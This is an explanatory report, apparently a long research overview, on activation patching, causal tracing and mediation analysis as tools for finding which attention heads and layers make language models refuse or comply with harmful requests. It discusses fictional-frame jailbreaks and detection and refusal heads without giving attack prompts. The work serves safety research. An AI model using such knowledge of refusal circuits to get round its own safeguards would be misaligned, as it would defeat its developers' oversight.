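# Activation Patching and Causal Tracing for Finding the Internal Cause of Unsafe Language Model Outputs

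## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into a repeat of the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations. Heimersheim and Nanda's practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), lists other names for it, including interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

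Safety researchers use activation patching when a language model has done something it should not have, such as answering a harmful request despite being trained to refuse such requests. The transcript contains the request and the answer, but it doesn't show which part of the model let the answer through. The part that normally detects harm may have missed it, or that part may have worked and a later one failed to turn the detection into a refusal. A developer who knew which had happened would know where to attempt a repair.

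A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as "this request is harmful", off the model's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points out that probes are observational, so they can show that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. Patching tests whether the model uses it by changing the internal state and observing how the output changes.

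### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). An attention head brings information from earlier token positions to the current one; an MLP block works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, an attention layer that receives the stream x and whose heads output h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on passes on x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

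After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. If one logit exceeds another by m, the first token is eᵐ times as probable as the second. The calculation from prompt to logits is called a forward pass, and every intermediate value is an activation.

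Here, a component is any part of the model's computation that an experimenter can intervene on. It can be as large as a layer or as small as one neuron in an MLP block. It can also be a direction, which is a vector along which the model is thought to represent some property, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to represent activations using a few active units. Even a small open model has many components to test. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head can be tested at every token position.

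After its initial training on text, a model doesn't reliably decline requests, so developers train it further to do so. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open models in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including safe responses to harmful requests. A variant adds written reasoning before the safety decision. In preference optimisation, each training prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and training shifts the model towards the chosen one. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content on 55.5% of 2,000 adversarial prompts before this training, 47.8% after plain fine-tuning, 45.3% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 21.8% after preference optimisation. Many failures therefore remain to be explained, and the training doesn't show which parts of the model produce refusals, because it adjusts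 the weights to improve the outputs without anyone deciding which attention heads should be responsible.

### One patch, step by step

The experimenter first needs two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. Suppose the model answered a harmful request because the user put it in a short fictional frame. The experimenter could pair this prompt with one that the model refuses, in which a neutral sentence replaces the frame. The frame and the neutral sentence should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other.

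Next, the experimenter runs the model on each prompt and stores all the activations. The run on the answered prompt is the source run. The experimenter then runs the refused prompt again, and in this receiving run overwrites one chosen activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with the stored value from the source run. This leaves earlier computations unchanged, and the model computes everything later as usual from a residual stream that now contains one contribution from the source run.

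Studies differ in what they overwrite. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models pick up a rule from examples, replaces a single attention head's output at one position, just before the matrix that projects it back into the residual stream. Patching the whole residual stream at that position would carry over far more information.

Finally, the experimenter scores the output. A common score is a logit difference, here the logit of a token that opens a compliant answer ("Sure") minus the logit of one that opens a refusal ("I", as in "I can't"). Nguyen and colleagues use the difference between the most probable refusal and compliance tokens. When their models reasoned before answering, they had to remove the reasoning first, because the opening token of a chain of thought is neither a refusal nor an answer.

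With invented numbers, let the score be +4 in the source run, where "Sure" is about 55 times as probable as "I", and −6 in the receiving run, where "I" is about 400 times as probable as "Sure". After the patch the score is −1. The raw change of 5 means little by itself, so researchers express it as a share of the gap between the two runs:

normalised effect = (patched score − receiving-run score) / (source-run score − receiving-run score)

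= (−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 5 / 10 = 0.5

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the output's score, and 1 means that it moved the score all the way to the source run's. Values can also fall outside that range. A patched score of −8 would give −0.2, meaning that the copied activation pushed the model further towards refusing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises logit differences in this way.

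At −1 the model still favours the refusal, so a pass-or-fail score would have recorded no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous scores for exploratory work because many components usually contribute, and with a threshold all the credit goes to whichever one happens to push the output past it. They also distrust probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

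The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that "Sure" and "I" become equally likely, the difference is 0 and the formula returns (0 + 6) / 10 = 0.6, a better result than the head above achieved. Checking the two logits separately exposes the problem, since real movement towards compliance should raise the logit for "Sure", not just lower the one for "I". Control patches also help. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, an effect counted only if it was larger than the effects of two controls. One patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected set. The other patched the suspected heads from a source prompt with the same rule but different tokens, to test whether the source prompt's content mattered.

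One patch tests one component on one pair of prompts. To search a model, the experimenter repeats the procedure for every candidate component and averages the results over many pairs. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched the residual stream layer by layer, kept the five layers with the largest effects, and then examined the attention heads and MLP blocks inside them.

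### Noising and denoising

The patch just described is called denoising. It copies an activation from a run where the model complied into one where it refused, which tests whether the component is sufficient to produce compliance. In noising, the experimenter instead runs the prompt the model answered, copies in the head's activation from the prompt it refused, and checks whether the model still complies. This tests whether the component is necessary for compliance.

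Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head, and both can be correct. If noising lowers the score from +4 to +3, the normalised effect is (3 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Noising one of two heads may show no effect if either head can produce the behaviour alone, while denoising only one may show no effect if the behaviour needs both.

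In denoising, copying a late component's activation from the source run can restore the behaviour even when the decisive step came many layers earlier, because that activation already reflects the earlier computation in that run. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at the last position of the last layer gives a normalised effect of 1 on any prompt pair, so the result does not help locate the cause.

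*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) studies two groups of attention heads, "detection" heads that respond to harmful content and "refusal" heads that push the model towards refusing. In six models, the researchers swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts and measured how strongly the refusal heads then wrote along the refusal direction. In five of the six, patching a neutral activation into a harmful run lowered that contribution by 19.5–34.6% of the gap between the runs, while patching a harmful activation into a neutral run raised it by 39.4–70.6%. The detection heads evidently influence the refusal heads, but the size of the measured effect depends on which run receives the patch.

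Whether a patch is called noising or denoising depends on the behaviour under study, which causes confusion when comparing papers. Copying an activation from a refused prompt into an answered one is noising if the behaviour is compliance and denoising if it is refusal. Many authors instead call the runs "clean" and "corrupted". Nguyen and colleagues call the run they patch into the "source", whereas this report calls it the receiving run.

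### Ablation and causal tracing

Ablation removes a component's contribution and doesn't require a second prompt. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average value of their input. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant.

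The choice of reference set matters because the average keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common. Wang and colleagues studied how a model works out which of two names should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An average over sentences of that kind would have kept the fact that one name appears twice, which is a clue to the answer, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Likewise, in a study of refusal, an average over harmful prompts alone would leave a component's general signal of harm in place. A third option, resample ablation, takes the replacement from a run on another input and is the same operation as noising.

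In causal tracing, the receiving run uses a damaged version of the original prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) devised the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how a model recalls facts. They first ran a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" normally and stored the activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the tokens naming the subject, which usually made the model lose the correct answer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of token vectors in general. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one stored state, at one layer and one token, and letting the rest of the calculation proceed. They counted a state as important if restoring it brought the correct answer back. They used ten samples of noise for each prompt.

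In the terms above, this is denoising with an artificial receiving run, and it is scored the same way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, reports the restored probability as a percentage of what the noise removed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures recovery by logit difference. It also picks out promising layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which takes little extra work and guards against layers that stood out by chance.

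Causal tracing is convenient because it doesn't require a matched prompt. However, users' prompts don't have noise added to their vectors, so the receiving run may be in a state the model never otherwise enters. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and replacing tokens can identify different components, and they recommend replacing tokens.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every component after it. If the output changes, the head may have affected the logits directly, through one later head, or through hundreds. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen paths.

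Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the idea to any set of routes and illustrated it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the network as a whole computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Give each appearance its own label:

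f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

An ordinary patch on f₀ changes x₃ and x₁ together, but a path patch can change either one alone. Setting only x₃ to the other prompt isolates f₀'s influence through f₁, while setting only x₁ to the other prompt isolates f₀'s direct influence on the output.

The distinction matters in practice for refusal. A head that detects harm might affect the output only through a later head that triggers the refusal. Or it might promote refusal directly, while the later head only strengthens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them, but it takes more work because the number of pairs of components grows with the square of the number of components.

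### Attribution patching

Each activation patch costs a forward pass, and a fine-grained search needs a great many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, that is, how fast the score changes as each activation changes. The estimate is

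change in score ≈ (source activation − receiving activation) · gradient of the score at the receiving activation

where the dot means: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the head from the earlier example outputs just two numbers, (0.2, 1.0) in the receiving run and (1.2, 0.5) in the source run, and the gradient is (3, −2). The estimated change is 1.0 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 4. The real patch moved the score by 5. This is a first-order approximation: it extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, and any curvature along the way becomes error. For one head at a time in GPT-2 XL, on a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda puts the saving at a factor of about 30,000.

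Nanda found that the approximation works decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream, where the change is too large for a linear approximation. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it misses important components. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would change the weight a lot. When a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. Their improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time.

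Nguyen and colleagues caution that attribution patching can even get the sign of an effect wrong, so a component that seems to promote refusal may actually suppress it. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to select candidates, then test the top ones with real patches. This removes false positives but does not recover components that attribution patching missed.

### The prompt pair fixes the question

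Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. If the two activations are equal, the measured effect is zero even if the model depends heavily on that component, so patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that the components patching locates depend on which prompts are compared. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that track the language. Components that register that the prompt is a statement about a place do the same thing in all three runs, so neither patch locates them.

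The fictional-frame example has a blind spot of this kind. In a standard language model, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. If the user writes the request before the frame, the activations at the request's tokens are therefore identical in the two runs. The computation that identifies the request as harmful may well happen at those tokens, but patching there could not reveal it.

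Pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as those of Nguyen and colleagues, vary the harm of the request, so they are useful for studying how a model refuses. They provide little evidence about why a particular frame got past the refusal, because neither prompt contains the frame. If the experimenter adds the frame to both prompts, the model may answer both requests. The source and receiving scores are then nearly equal, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. In that case, the experimenter needs a different score, perhaps an internal one like the refusal heads' contribution in *From Detection to Refusal*.

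Small changes to the contrast can matter too. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) examined a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a larger number. Earlier work had used a contrast sentence whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads that mattered for the original sentences also mattered for this contrast, probably because "00" would still be a wrong answer. When they changed "01" to "00", the heads that do the comparing became less important in the contrast sentence, so comparing it with the original made them easier to identify. This evidence is indirect, because they measured importance with their own attribution method instead of patching, but it shows that one digit can determine whether a contrast removes the computation under study.

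A patching result thus measures how much swapping a particular activation changed the output, for a given pair of prompts and a given score, with the rest of the model in the state that the receiving run put it in. Investigators usually want to make a broader claim, such as that this component causes the model to comply with harmful requests. This is a localisation, a claim that a named set of components causes a behaviour, and it needs further evidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of prompts as part of what defines the behaviour, and warn that an account that holds on one set of prompts generally does not carry over to another. A patch alone also does not show that the behaviour would disappear without the component, or rule out that the effect depended on a combination of activations that the patch itself created.

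## Theory: what a patch measures

Epidemiologists often know that an exposure changes an outcome and want to know what share of the change passes through an intermediate step. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that defines and estimates that share. Its definitions apply to neural networks almost unchanged, and they explain why noising and denoising the same component can give different results.

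### Direct and indirect effects

In this literature, the treatment is what the experimenter changes and the outcome is what the experimenter measures. A mediator is a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Here the drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

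Here a means taking the drug and a' means not taking it. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes with the drug, and M(a') is the amount the same patient takes without it. Y(a, M(a)), or Y(a) for short, is the patient's outcome with the drug and the amount of aspirin taken with it. The total effect of the drug is Y(a) − Y(a').

For the direct effect, the experimenter changes the drug and holds the aspirin fixed, but has to decide at what level. Pearl distinguishes two choices. The controlled direct effect fixes the aspirin at one level for everybody. The natural direct effect fixes it at whatever each patient would have taken without the drug:

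natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter supplies the aspirin.

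The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding the aspirin fixed closes the path through aspirin, but there is no variable to hold fixed that would close the direct path and leave the other one open. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin that the patient would have taken with it:

natural indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

If a and a' are two prompts and M is an attention head, this is what denoising measures, with a as the source run.

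### Why a network allows what a clinic does not

Y(a, M(a')) is a nested counterfactual, because it places one hypothetical inside another. It is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but uses as much aspirin as they would have without it. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls such quantities "cross-world" and notes that no real-world experiment can observe them. Once a doctor has given a patient the drug, the doctor can't find out how much aspirin that patient would have used without it.

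Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomized crossover trial, in which participants go through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and the mediator interact to cause the disease, randomizing both still doesn't separate the effects. Such a trial can, however, estimate the fraction of exposure-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling the mediator.

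Statisticians therefore add assumptions. Pearl's main assumption is roughly that no unmeasured factor influences both how much aspirin people take and how well they recover. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins and colleagues, 2020) avoids nested counterfactuals by splitting the treatment into separable parts, so that a future trial could give patients one part without the other.

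None of this is necessary for a network, because the experimenter can run the same model on the same prompt as often as needed, and the activations will be the same if the weights and input are unchanged. Noising a component with its activation from the source run a' gives Y(a, M(a')) directly.

### The transfer to language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about occupations. A sentence such as "The nurse said that" corresponded to the patient. The treatment replaced "nurse" with "man", and the outcome was the probability of the anti-stereotypical next word ("he") divided by that of the stereotypical one ("she").

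In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after the nurse sentence, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set one component to the value it takes under "man". To measure the direct effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man" and held the component at its "nurse" value.

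The researchers tested single neurons and attention heads in five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. For neurons, they intervened at the occupation word in 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 occupations. For attention heads, they used two existing sets of pronoun puzzles, Winobias and Winogender, and swapped "she" for "he". They replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each earlier token, rather than its output.

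The total effect on the occupation sentences averaged 112 in GPT-2 small, against 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. On Winobias, patching 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. For neurons, about 4% were enough. Vig and colleagues concluded that the bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network carries much of it. These comparisons make the bias look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, so the 10 heads match a net total in which other heads partly cancel one another.

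When attention heads were patched one at a time, their effects added up to within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, far less than the 112.3 from patching all neurons at once. This gap is a sign that components interact.

Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of a head added up to approximately the total effect. This always holds in a linear model, but in a transformer it also requires that changing the component shift the outcome by the same amount whether the rest of the model is processing the original sentence or the altered one. Vig and colleagues stated this condition, which statisticians call a no-interaction assumption, and checked it by plotting the two shifts against each other for every head and every Winobias example. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an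 R² of 0.78, so the assumption held fairly well for these heads and these prompts.

### Four runs and two answers

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives what a patch measures when that assumption fails. The derivation needs only four runs. Let a be a prompt that the model answers, a' a similar prompt that it refuses, and Y a score that rises with compliance. The scores below are invented.

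| Run | Prompt | Component's activation comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) | a | a | 4 |
| Y(a', M(a)), denoised | a' | a | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a')), noised | a | a' | 1 |
| Y(a', M(a')) | a' | a' | 0 |

Denoising compares the second run with the fourth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference the pure indirect effect, or PIE:

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 1 − 0 = 1

Noising compares the first run with the third:

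noising estimate = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 4 − 1 = 3

Subtracting one from the other leaves an expression in all four scores, the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

So the noising estimate equals PIE + INT. The pure direct effect, which is the effect of the rest of the model alone, is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 1. The three parts add up to the total effect, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

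The component alone raises the score by 1 and the rest of the model alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 4. The extra 2 appears only when both are in the state that prompt a puts them in. Noising removes both the component's own contribution and the extra 2, so the score falls by 3. Denoising inserts the component into a run where the rest of the model is still in its refusing state, so the score rises by only 1. Two investigators could therefore correctly calculate that 75% of the effect passes through this component if they used noising, or 25% if they used denoising.

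The interaction can also be negative. In the fictional-frame example, denoising the head moved the score by 5 and noising it moved the score by 1, so the interaction is −4. The head can produce substantial compliance when the rest of the model is refusing, but when the frame is present, the rest of the model complies almost as strongly without the head's contribution.

At the other extreme, the interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act on the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so both pure effects are zero. In a network, denoising such a component would restore none of the behaviour, while noising it would remove all of it.

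In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' derivation, only noising estimates contain interaction, so their claim that it has been present in every activation patching study is too broad. Denoising leaves it out, and so does causal tracing, which is denoising with a noised prompt as a'. Mean ablation fits neither formula, because the average it inserts is not the activation any single prompt produces.

### One name for two quantities

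Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for both estimates. Pearl holds the treatment at its baseline, and Vig and colleagues follow him, so their indirect effect is a denoising estimate. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) holds the treatment at its active value and mentions the other version as an alternative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use the active value, because noising is the more common practice. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland originally used the terms "pure" direct effect and "total" indirect effect, and Pearl later introduced the word "natural".

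| Quantity | How to compute it | Pearl; Vig and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | denoising | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect (PIE) |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | noising | total effect minus natural direct effect | natural indirect effect (NIE) |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | noised run minus the run on a' | natural direct effect | pure direct effect (PDE) |
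| Difference between the noising and denoising estimates | all four runs | no separate name | interaction effect (INT) |

Two papers may therefore use "natural indirect effect" for different measurements, one from denoising and the other from noising, so comparing their formulas is safer than relying on the name.

The interaction term comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes how he divides a total effect into four parts: the pure indirect effect, the mediated interaction, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. The mediated interaction is the same four-score expression as INT. If the mediator is fixed at its baseline value, M(a'), the reference interaction is zero and the controlled direct effect equals the pure direct effect, which gives the three-part sum above.

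Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat this interaction term as a nuisance even though it can carry clinical and biological information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of the term in networks. A large positive interaction indicates that a component works together with something else on the same prompt, and a large negative one indicates that the rest of the model can partly replace the component. Neither estimate alone shows this.

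### Where the interaction comes from

The residual stream lets information bypass any component in a transformer. An attention head adds its output, h, to the rest of the stream, r, which is the sum of the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive only the sum r + h. A patch replaces h and leaves r as it was in the run on the receiving prompt. The same is true of an MLP block, where r is the stream the block reads from.

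This creates what causal inference calls a "recanting witness", a variable that lies both on the path through the mediator and on a path around it. In a study of patients, standard experiments cannot recover the effect along a single path when such a variable is present. In a network, the experimenter can compute any combination of runs, so no data are missing. But later layers process r and h jointly, and when they do so nonlinearly, part of the result comes from the interaction between r and h and cannot be attributed to either alone.

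Let Ψ be the computation from this point in the stream to the final score. The four runs have scores Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r' + h), Ψ(r + h') and Ψ(r' + h'), where the primed values come from a'. Suppose the stream is a single number, r and h are both 1 on prompt a and both 0 on a', and Ψ squares its input. The scores are 2² = 4, 1² = 1, 1² = 1 and 0, as in the table of runs. If Ψ doubles its input instead, the scores are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so noising and denoising both give 2 and the interaction is zero. Noising and denoising also give equal effects, with no interaction, whenever Ψ is affine. An affine function only multiplies its inputs by constants, adds them up and adds a constant.

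For functions that curve, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M = h − h' is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B = r − r' is the change in the bypass, and H is the average curvature of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the four runs. In the squaring example, the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction is therefore at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature in that region. Halving both changes cuts this limit to a quarter, but cuts an ordinary effect only by about half. Patching in either direction therefore tends to give similar results when the two prompts put the model in similar states.

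To test the formula on six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as it should when only δ_M changes.

Since Ψ includes the calculation of the score, the choice of score also matters. For example, a component that always adds 2 to the difference between the logits of "Sure" and "I", whatever the rest of the model does, has zero interaction on the logit scale. Suppose that these are the only two possible tokens and that, without the component, the difference is −4 on prompt a' and 0 on prompt a. Denoising then raises the probability of "Sure" from 2% to 12%, while noising lowers it from 88% to 50%. The component shifts the logit difference by the same amount in both runs, so the interaction of 28 percentage points comes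 entirely from the conversion to probabilities. This is another reason to prefer logit differences.

### How far the two estimates diverge

Researchers mostly use patching to rank components and then study those at the top of the list. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore ranked all the attention heads of several models twice, by noising and by denoising, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

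| Task | How the second prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | the names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, from Vig and colleagues | a gendered substitution | 0.603 |
| Completing a year with a later one | the last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

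The correlation was sometimes lower in larger models. It fell to 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the name task with unrelated names, and to 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the year task. With correlations this low, the top heads from one direction are almost no help in predicting the top heads from the other.

The two name-task rows involve the same model and the same behaviour, and differ only in the contrast prompt. How far noising and denoising agree therefore depends partly on the choice of contrast prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. Counting changed words is a poor measure of that similarity, since the year task changes only two digits and still has a correlation of 0.513. The formula uses the distance between activations, which an experimenter can measure directly.

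The no-interaction result of Vig and colleagues fits this account. Their test for heads changed a single pronoun, so the activations changed little.

A patching method can score perfectly on a benchmark without being tested under the conditions that make noising and denoising disagree in trained models. Some benchmarks use Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so that the correct answer is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them the interaction between a component and its bypass was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects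 of a component and its bypass usually add.

### Harmful and harmless prompts

Many studies of refusal pair a harmful request with a harmless one on another subject, such as a question about building a weapon with one about baking bread. These prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in harm. The component and its bypass can therefore both change a lot between prompts, and the layers after them are far from affine, so large interactions are likely. This is an inference from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula and from other tasks, since they did not test refusal.

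*From Detection to Refusal* provides some evidence for it. Denoising the detection heads had a larger effect than noising them in five of six models, so the interaction, which is the noising estimate minus the denoising estimate, was negative in those five.

One remedy is to pair more similar prompts, such as a request to open the lock on one's own front door and a request to open a neighbour's. This makes the interaction smaller but also changes which components the comparison can reveal. In the name task, some heads that detect a repeated name show up only with the less similar contrast prompt, because the more similar one also repeats a name.

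The other remedy is to patch in both directions and report the difference. This adds one patched run per component, since all components share the same two unpatched runs. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at one position takes 2,050 runs per prompt pair instead of 1,026. With all four scores for each head, an investigator can see which heads' effects depend strongly on the rest of the model and avoid quoting a single percentage for those heads.

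### Pearl's ladder

Pearl also sorts causal questions by the kind of evidence they require, in a hierarchy often called the ladder of causation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels its three rungs seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung, association, covers questions such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second, intervention, covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, counterfactual, covers questions about cases that have already happened, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Evidence from one rung is generally not enough to answer a question on the next.

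*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to refusal. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations provides evidence on the first rung only. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked.

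Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second rung and think researchers often describe its results in third-rung language. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as going beyond what the method had established. The study assigned claims to rungs partly by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so it measures loose wording. Joshi and colleagues do not present it as a count of false findings.

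It is debatable whether patching can reach the third rung. A counterfactual calculation infers the hidden factors behind an observed case, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second of these steps and lacks the causal model that the other two require. This is a serious obstacle in studies of patients, whose hidden factors have to be inferred. A forward pass, however, has no hidden factors once the experimenter has the weights and the prompt, and if the model chose its words at random, the experimenter can store the random seed. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model permits counterfactual reasoning, and a network's weights specify its computation completely. A patched rerun therefore seems to give the exact counterfactual answer for a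 particular activation on a particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues leave the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide to future research.

This objection is stronger against claims stated in human terms. An investigator may want to know whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The patch replaces a vector that probably carries the topic and phrasing of the source prompt along with any recognition of harm, and the weights contain no labels that distinguish these parts.

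An average over hundreds of prompt pairs describes how a model tends to behave on prompts of that kind. To investigate a single failure, researchers can patch the run that went wrong. This can show that the model would have refused if a particular activation had been replaced. Replacing a different activation might also have produced a refusal, and ruling that out requires testing the other components.

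## Theory: why redundancy hides causes

Patching the other components one at a time fails as a test when they can substitute for one another, because a patch changes one component while another keeps the output the same.

### Two components, either or both

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each make a model answer a harmful request. Both are active on prompt a, which the model answers, and neither is active on prompt a', which it refuses. The compliance score is 4 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR circuit. In an AND circuit, the score is 4 only if both heads are active.

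| Head A | Head B | Score in OR circuit | Score in AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 4 | 4 |
| active | inactive | 4 | 0 |
| inactive | active | 4 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

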